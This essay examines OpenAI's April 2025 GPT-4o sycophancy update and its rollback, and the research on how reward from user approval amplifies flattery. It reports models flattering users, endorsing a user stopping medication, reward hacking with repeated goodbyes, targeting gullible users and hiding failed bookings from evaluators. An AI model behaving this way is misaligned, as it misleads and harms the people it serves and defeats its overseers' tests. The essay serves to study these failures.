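# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a test of market correction

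## Sycophancy, user feedback and what market correction requires

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, using training that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version praised people and agreed with them so freely that many objected. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports that it had praised a business idea for selling literal excrement on a stick and had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The episode appears to show a market correcting itself, since customers protested against a defect and the seller removed it. It is less clear whether the same thing happens when a chatbot pleases its users at their expense in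 ways they do not see.

### Overt and subtle sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, though researchers define the term differently. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, applies it to a model that seeks human approval "in unwanted ways". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) limits it to affirming a user's stance against the facts or sound judgement, and notes that other writers also include emotional validation, avoidance of pushback and excessive praise. A model should agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation where the context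 calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

Suppose a user plans to leave a salaried job and put $40,000 of savings into a breakfast delivery service. Each breakfast will sell for $8 and cost $9 to cook and deliver, and the user expects growth to close the gap. An overtly sycophantic reply would call the plan brilliant, praise the user's courage and urge them to resign on Monday. A subtly sycophantic reply might call it a promising idea with a clear customer, suggest a loyalty card and a better name, and advise keeping an eye on costs as orders grow. Each of those remarks is defensible, but the reply leaves out that every order loses a dollar, so growth would increase the loss. The user comes away believing that a competent reader has checked the plan.

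Sycophancy is overt when the flattery or agreement is so obvious that the user recognises it, and subtle when the user takes the agreement or validation for honest judgement. The label therefore depends on the user as well as the wording. An accountant might see at once what the advice about loyalty cards leaves out, and an elated user might take "brilliant" for a considered verdict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade replies on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Much subtle sycophancy would fall under its separate grades for omitting a concern and for validating a claim implicitly.

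### How a chatbot learns from approval

A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model first learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, reward signals score each reply, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The weight the company gives each signal shapes the finished model.

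Some scores come from a separate model called a preference model. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The preference model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which reply a person would pick, and its prediction serves as the reward. If the raters tend to favour agreement, the reward is likely to favour it too.

Training can then increase the model's tendency to agree with users. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which training maximises reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward. Suppose a model initially goes along with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies. If agreeing replies all score exactly one point more than correcting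 replies, the agreeing share rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. If correcting replies scored higher, agreement would fall. If the model almost never endorsed the false belief to begin with, agreement would remain rare at these values of β.

Before a general release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. It says it looks at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. These measure what people approve of and keep using, but not whether the advice was right or what came of it. If the breakfast seller gives the tactful reply a thumbs-up and comes back the next day with questions about logos, the test counts both the rating and the return as positive results.

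### Warnings before April 2025

Well before the update, Sharma and colleagues had tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

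To test whether human judgement was partly responsible for sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had already compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those labels. No single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so the data both encouraged and discouraged sycophancy.

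In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions and asked crowd-workers to choose between a reply that corrected the mistake and explained why, and one that endorsed it persuasively. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder. The test was difficult because the researchers had picked the agreeing replies from thousands of candidates and the workers could not look anything up. It was easier in that the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas chatbot users often rate replies about their own beliefs. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 was a weaker safeguard than the workers. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time and, on the hardest misconceptions, above a full explanation 45% of the time.

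Later work suggests that human raters do not simply prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons. For each, they calculated the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, from which Sharma's team had drawn its pairs. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of judgements from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users brought mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with minus 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot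 Arena's voters are real users choosing the answer they like, as are people who press a thumbs-up button, so the concern that user feedback rewards sycophancy still applies to personal matters.

OpenAI had also written a rule against sycophancy in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had announced a major revision in February, and the version of 11 April was in force when the update went out. Its section "Don't be sycophantic" requires the facts in an answer to stay the same whatever opinion the user has voiced. When asked to judge a user's ideas or work, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The worked examples include subtle sycophancy. In one, a user submits a haiku that breaks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, and a warm reply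 full of specific compliments counts as a violation because it never mentions the pattern. OpenAI conceded that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, and a released model's behaviour still depended on the reward signals and the tests.

### Market correction as a chain

In the same document, OpenAI gives wide latitude to outside developers who build products on its models, trusting that any who restrict their users too heavily will be "less competitive in an open market". By the same reasoning, a sycophantic chatbot that misleads its users would lose them.

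Market correction here means that a firm fixes a product defect because customers complain or leave, or because it expects them to. For this to happen, users must notice the defect, dislike it, and attribute it to the product rather than to bad luck or their own mistakes. Enough of them must complain or leave to matter to the firm, and the firm must then remove the defect rather than just make it harder to see. If any of these steps fails, the defect remains unless someone else intervenes.

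In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two responses of dissatisfied customers exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Exit costs a firm money, but the firm has to guess why customers left. Voice supplies the reason, though a firm can ignore it when nobody seems ready to leave. A thumbs-down is about the easiest form of voice, and a company that trains on thumbs data can respond to it without anyone reading a complaint. But the company also trains on thumbs-up ratings, so where users like a defect, training quickly makes it worse.

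With advice, market correction can fail at the first step, when buyers judge quality. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can do this. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which buyers inspect before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, whose quality they learn by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge reliably even after using the product. In car repair, the standard example, the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's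 family, so patients who could check the advice apparently had less surgery.

Candour about a business plan is also a credence quality. Its absence resembles what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment, where a customer needs an elaborate service and receives a simple one. The breakfast seller needed someone to go through the figures and got encouragement. A car owner notices undertreatment when the engine fails to start, but the breakfast service will fail months later, and its owner can blame the suppliers, the neighbourhood or the weather.

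Theory does not settle whether competition cures such problems. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition makes honesty profitable for experts if customers are alike, if diagnosis and repair are so much cheaper together that a customer stays with one expert, and if either the customer can verify which service the expert provided or the law holds the expert liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model two competing suppliers whose customers differ in patience and in the cost of getting a second opinion, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. Neither model transfers directly, because a mechanic earns more by selling unneeded work while a chatbot company gains by keeping users content, but the importance of checking does. A user can put the same plan to a rival chatbot within a minute, which a motorist with a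 dismantled engine cannot do, though the second opinion helps only if the rival is less sycophantic.

### Where the chain runs, and what would show it

There are four cases, depending on whether a user notices the sycophancy and whether they dislike it. A user who has not noticed it counts here as someone who "dislikes it" if they would object on finding out.

| | User dislikes it | User does not dislike it |
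|---|---|---|
| **User notices** | Gushing praise that grates. The user complains or leaves, and the firm has a reason to act. | Open flattery that the user enjoys. The user gives a thumbs-up and stays. |
| **User does not notice** | Tactful validation that the user would resent. No complaint comes until somebody exposes it. | Tactful validation that the user would welcome even if they knew. Exposure changes little. |

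Market correction works without outside help only when users both notice and dislike what the model is doing. Users who would resent the flattery but have missed it need someone else to point it out, perhaps a researcher or a journalist. Once they know, they can press the firm to change by complaining or leaving. Flattery that people recognise and enjoy is a harder case because it is debatable whether it is a defect at all. Enjoying compliments on a poem does little harm, but someone who resigns from a job because of them may lose a good deal, and so may their family. If users enjoy the flattery, pressure to change would have to come from the firm's own standards, the people harmed, or the law.

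The same reply can also affect people differently, while the company sees totals. If a tenth of users find a new tone repellent and the rest mildly like it, average ratings in an A/B test could well improve. But with hundreds of millions of users, even a small minority can fill social media with complaints.

April 2025 can be read in two ways. If correction works generally, OpenAI and its rivals learned from the embarrassment that people want honest advice, and users learned from the screenshots what to look out for. Subtle sycophancy should then also have fallen on tests that do not rely on users noticing it, and less sycophantic models should have gained users. If the market corrects only crude flattery, the protest removed what people could see but left the incentive behind it in place. Users should then keep rewarding subtle sycophancy, and a firm that cuts back on validation should come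 under pressure to restore it. Georgetown Law reports a similar warning from AI experts that the April update was an obvious case and that models may develop more skilful sycophancy that is harder to detect.

Neither prediction is easy to check. Subtle sycophancy might decline because a company's own researchers test for it or because courts and regulators intervene, and neither would be a correction by customers. People also choose chatbots for price, speed and skill, so a candid model may win users despite its candour. The most informative evidence comes from companies that make a model less flattering while users still remember the old one, and from experiments that record both which replies people prefer and whether they can recognise sycophantic ones.

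## How the update was trained (early 2025 to 24 April)

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each involving a new round of post-training. OpenAI says its staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them in a single model, and then evaluate that model for launch.

The update that began reaching users on 24 April 2025 came out of this routine. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, aiming for a model that was better at science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company kept the handful that scored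 highest on tests of intelligence and safety, including the one it eventually released, which it called HH.

### OpenAI's account

The candidate changes included better use of user feedback, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. A week after the release, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

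The post says that one of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

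In the newspaper's blunter account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH after its withdrawal concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different repairs. OpenAI could fix the problem by turning down one weight if the thumbs signal caused it. If the combination of changes was at fault, OpenAI would also have to test changes together, because no single one would look dangerous.

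OpenAI's two posts differ on how new the thumbs signal was. In the first, OpenAI says it already uses thumbs data to teach its models to apply the *Model Spec*, and blames the update on too much attention to "short-term feedback". In the second, it calls the signal an addition. Both could be true if earlier training had used the ratings differently, for instance to select example conversations, and the April update was the first to turn them into a reward. OpenAI has not said whether this happened. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the day the second post appeared, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

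OpenAI has never published the weights it gave its reward signals, before or after the change. It also hasn't published sycophancy scores for HH and its predecessor, or any ablations, which are experiments that retrain a model without one of the changes to see whether the fault disappears. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, how much came from the other changes, and how much was already there.

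### How harmless changes can add up

An invented example shows how changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose that a reply's total reward is a weighted average of two scores, with weight w on thumbs data and 1 − w on the primary reward signal. The would-be breakfast seller asks about the delivery plan. An honest reply, which points out that every order loses a dollar, scores 0.70 on the primary signal and 0.55 on thumbs. A flattering reply scores 0.40 and 0.90. The totals are:

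- honest reply: 0.70(1 − w) + 0.55w = 0.70 − 0.15w
- flattering reply: 0.40(1 − w) + 0.90w = 0.40 + 0.50w

The flattering reply wins once 0.65w exceeds 0.30, or when w is above about 0.46. Suppose engineers are considering three changes, each of which adds 0.16 to w. One might introduce the thumbs signal, while the others raise w indirectly by making the primary signal worse at telling good replies from bad ones. The last column of the table applies the e^(βr) formula from the previous section, with β = 10 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply.

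| Changes adopted | w | Honest reply's reward | Flattering reply's reward | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 5% |
| Any one | 0.16 | 0.676 | 0.480 | 12% |
| Any two | 0.32 | 0.652 | 0.560 | 28% |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 53% |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one only when all three changes are combined. Testing each change separately would lead a team to underestimate their combined effect. Each change alone raises flattery by about 8 percentage points, so a team that added up the three effects would expect the combined model to flatter about 28% of the time, but it does so 53% of the time.

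### A published experiment with user reactions

Meta has published a broadly similar experiment, including its weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the company's Meta AI chatbot partly on Love reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to a reply. They chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. The association was weaker for thumbs-up ratings.

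The team first trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. It then trained three versions of the chatbot. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team then assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Users attach a heart to about one message in a thousand, so these increases took the count from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to roughly 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller rise was only just statistically significant. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores also slipped. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship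 support and casual companionship.

The version with the highest weight also showed reward hacking, earning reward through a trick instead of better answers. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and past messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn.

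Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and hearts are rarer and more sentimental than thumbs ratings. Their reward model still shows what a signal based on approval can miss. Across ten earlier models, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use, but it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. The team limited its influence by keeping its weight low and relying on the other two rewards, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary signal.

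### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Rewarding a model for approval does not always make it agree more with false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues work out when it does. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and treat each reply as either agreeing with that belief or correcting it. They assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited human comparisons and that training finds the exact optimum, neither of which holds in practice.

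Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing replies the model might write before this training, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, where r is a reply's reward and β is the strength of the training. Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When β is small, this means agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward. As β grows, the highest rewards have more and more influence on m₁ and m₀.

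Training harder on the same reward can reverse its effect if a few replies score very highly. Suppose that a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies and that every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score 0 and the other 10% are so charming that they score 5. Agreeing replies average only 0.5, so light training at β = 0.1 lowers their share slightly, to 19%. Harder training at β = 1 raises it to 59%, and almost all of those replies are the charming kind. A company could therefore find that a reward is safe in a light trial and still get a sycophantic model when it trains harder.

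Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the people who rate the replies. In the standard model of how raters compare replies, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the replies' scores. If the raters' choices fit that model, agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of a rater choosing agreement over correction are positive. The log-odds of a choice with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so near-unanimous choices affect the average much more than narrow ones.

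Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than corrections. For example, if nine-tenths of agreeing replies are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are absurd and win 2% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are slightly negative because raters reject the absurd replies so decisively, even though the mild replies still earn more than corrections do.

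The paper also conjectures that the bias towards agreement should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do with thumbs ratings, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to mark down a correction. The paper does not test this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a pattern that fits. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, the margin in favour of agreeable replies rose from 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake to 16.3 when much was. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data (unrelated to OpenAI's HH), where paid workers played the part of users, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including the topics people raised, so the contrast is only suggestive.

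Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They used questions where the user had included a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Some of that gap may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups, and one instruction asked the model to support the user.

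They also checked whether these gaps predicted the effects of optimisation. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had received a higher reward and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

### The exception of Starling

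Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a reward model that could make replies less sycophantic. They asked OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, to comment on poems. In some prompts the user said they liked the poem, and in others that they disliked it. They measured sycophancy by how much the comments followed the user's opinion. They then applied best-of-N sampling with up to 32 comments per poem.

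When Papadatos and Freedman chose comments with the Starling project's reward model, sycophancy clearly fell as N rose. With UltraRM, a larger reward model, sycophancy increased with N. Starling's model was trained only on synthetic comparisons, while UltraRM's data included human ones, so they suggest that Starling's model may have avoided some human bias. They also suggest that it may have been too small to learn a preference for flattery.

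The Starling result may depend on the method of optimisation as well as the reward. Starling's developers had used the same reward model to train OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning, and the resulting chatbot was slightly more sycophantic than the original, though these tests used only 100 poems. The Starling result still counts against the idea that learning from preferences always makes models more sycophantic. It also makes OpenAI's claim that its primary signal had restrained sycophancy plausible, though nobody outside the company can check that claim.

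### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward for every agreeing reply when the user's belief is false. If m₁ exceeds m₀, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀). Otherwise, no penalty is needed. In the example with the charming replies, a penalty of about 1.76 points at β = 1 would bring agreement back from 59% to 20%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase. But it only restores agreement to its level before this stage of training, so any sycophancy the model already had would remain.

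The paper did not test the correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a reward model's internal activity as input, on about 400 examples labelled as sycophantic or not. When they subtracted the probe's score from the reward, best-of-N sampling made the comments on poems less sycophantic. This was true even for UltraRM, whose unmodified reward made them more sycophantic.

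Both methods depend on a reliable detector of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reply can endorse a belief through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality, and that a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. The tactful reply to the breakfast seller contains no claim that the plan is profitable, so a detector that flags only open agreement would miss it. Training could then replace gushing replies with tactful ones that are just as misleading.

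### Automated judges and memory

A sycophantic reward can come from language models as well as from raters, because developers also use models as judges, with written instructions on what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions can encourage agreement. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness were to reward replies to users that "validate their views". Those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

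For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model twice, once with instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. This gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. When the researchers instead chose 20 values at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment shows that such instructions can increase sycophancy in one small model, but not how often they do so in commercial training.

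Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from personal information, which matters here because the April update also changed how GPT-4o used memory. They gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, messages designed to invite misplaced agreement, and put a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user before some of them. The profile raised misplaced agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

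A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The effect weakened when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the question. But even without a profile, previous personal conversation raised agreement by about 2 points.

These results make OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributed more plausible. They do not show that memory drove the April failure, because the users were synthetic and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test HH. They also suggest that tests starting from a blank conversation can miss sycophancy, since a model that corrects an anonymous tester may still agree with a regular user whose hopes and history it has stored.

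### Users who are easily swayed

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published a warning about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, played by a second language model. This model rated each reply on a ten-point scale, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, an online summary of the study. The researchers turned especially good and bad ratings into the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

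At first, the chatbot could get high ratings from every simulated user by behaving badly. In one setting, users described urges towards drugs, violence or theft and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges. In another, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and users marked it down for admitting the error. The model mostly behaved well before training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful acts and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

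Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having most users prefer sound advice and only a small share reward encouragement of a harmful urge. The prompts included background on each user, which described those in the small group as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when the background did not mention gullibility.

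Training produces this split because it doesn't require the model to treat all users alike. Encouraging a swayed user raises that user's rating without lowering anyone else's, so the highest average reward comes from giving each group what it likes.

For the same reason, average ratings would not reveal the harm. Suppose that 98% of users get the same good advice from the old and new versions and approve of 90% of replies. The remaining 2% approve of 60% of the old version's replies and 95% of the new version's, because those replies are what they want to hear. The overall approval rate rises from 89.4% to 90.1%, so an A/B test would show a small improvement, all of it from the users the new version harms.

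Standard tests did little better. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the latter from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. Scores often barely changed even when all users were easily swayed, and when only 2% were, the scores matched the original model's. Testers who behaved like the majority of users, who are not easily swayed, would also miss the problem because the model would give them sensible answers.

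The safeguards the researchers tried could also hide the problem. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved benchmark scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour. The researchers also tried using a separate model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Travellers might never suspect that this advice was covering up a failed booking, whereas they would soon discover a false confirmation.

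The study involved no real people, and the paper acknowledges that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. It argues that the danger remains as long as a small minority of real users rate replies in a similar way. HH differed in that its flattery was not confined to a small group, but the A/B test still did not reveal the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the trial preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return each day.

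## The launch decision, the complaints and the reversal (April 2025)

Before OpenAI released HH, the new version of GPT-4o, users in the A/B test liked it, but staff who had spent time talking to it thought something was off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it.

### The decision to launch

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI describes how it checked new versions of GPT-4o at the time. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some measures of deception and hallucination (invented facts), which it used more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced model designers held long conversations with the model, which the company called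 a "vibe check", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

HH's offline results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its own *Model Spec* prohibited it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

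The A/B test was the strongest evidence for release. OpenAI gave several finalists to different users, who preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the newspaper. Training had already rewarded GPT-4o for replies that users liked. OpenAI then selected for approval again by choosing the finalist that users liked best, much as best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring reply.

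Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a returning user shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people may also return to a chatbot because it makes them feel clever, and a count of visits does not distinguish the two motives. OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences for an August 2024 update. It wrote in the release notes that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet explain exactly how the replies differed.

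The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to one member, the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI, however, says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though some also said the model felt slightly off. Both accounts may be accurate. The Slack discussion could have happened outside the formal testing, or the testers could have recorded as "tone" what their colleagues called sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

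If nobody had identified the problem, OpenAI needed a better test, but if a team had identified it by name, the company needed a rule that let such a warning stop a launch. Either way, OpenAI weighed what it calls its experts' "subjective flags" against good test results and released HH because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI expected so little reaction that it did not plan to announce the update proactively. Its release notes for 25 April mention "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. That may be a favourable way of describing the same eagerness that bothered the Model Behavior team. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) collects posts from launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the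 update had "improved both intelligence and personality", and Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design, called it "super engaging".

### Why users can approve a model that the public mocks

*Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes an explanation from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared HH to New Coke. Coca-Cola introduced that sweeter recipe in 1985 after it won taste tests, but customers demanded the old one back. A flattering answer probably wins when a user compares two replies side by side, but flattery in every reply becomes tiresome. In its first explanation, OpenAI similarly said it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

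A test can also mislead when most people like a change and a few hate it. Suppose one user in a thousand objects strongly to the new tone. A trial with 100,000 people would include 100 objectors, and a release to 500 million weekly users would include 500,000. If one objector in a hundred posted a screenshot, the trial would produce one post, which readers might dismiss as a fluke, and the release would produce 5,000. OpenAI has not said how many people took part in its test.

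Those 100 objectors would hardly affect the trial's averages. Suppose each group has 100,000 people who each rate one reply, 90% of ratings on the old version are positive, and every objector gives the new version a thumbs-down. Approval would fall by only 0.09 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.13 points, so the company could not reliably detect the loss. To find the objectors, it would have to look for strong dislike separately, for instance by reading the comments people leave with a thumbs-down.

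People in a trial also can't easily compare experiences. They may not know that they have a new version, and few of their friends will have it. Someone who receives an absurd compliment may think their question prompted it, or may enjoy it. After a general release, they can go online and find thousands of others receiving similar compliments.

If Piper was right, most users would eventually have tired of HH. But if only a small minority was behind the protest, most users might have continued to like HH, in which case OpenAI withdrew a version that the majority preferred. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company's "most vocal users" hated HH, which fits a minority but does not establish its size. According to VentureBeat (2025), Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, especially for brainstorming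 and design. OpenAI has never published its ratings or return rates for the days when everyone had HH, which might have settled the question.

### From release to rollback

Complaints began before HH's general release. On 18 April, Craig Weiss wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met" (Entrepreneur, *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*, 2025). On 22 April, Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, blamed the 27 March update, known internally as GG. OpenAI left GG in place and went ahead with the next update.

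OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday the 25th. By the end of Friday, Altman had announced the improved personality, conceded in a reply that it "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery), and promised a fix. PC Gamer (2025) dates that reply to 25 April, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quoted it the next day.

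Users posted examples throughout the weekend while OpenAI monitored usage and feedback. On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though parts of it were very good. He said fixes would come that day and during the week. By then, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had decided to abandon HH and return to GG. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation to reduce the flattery while it prepared the full reversal.

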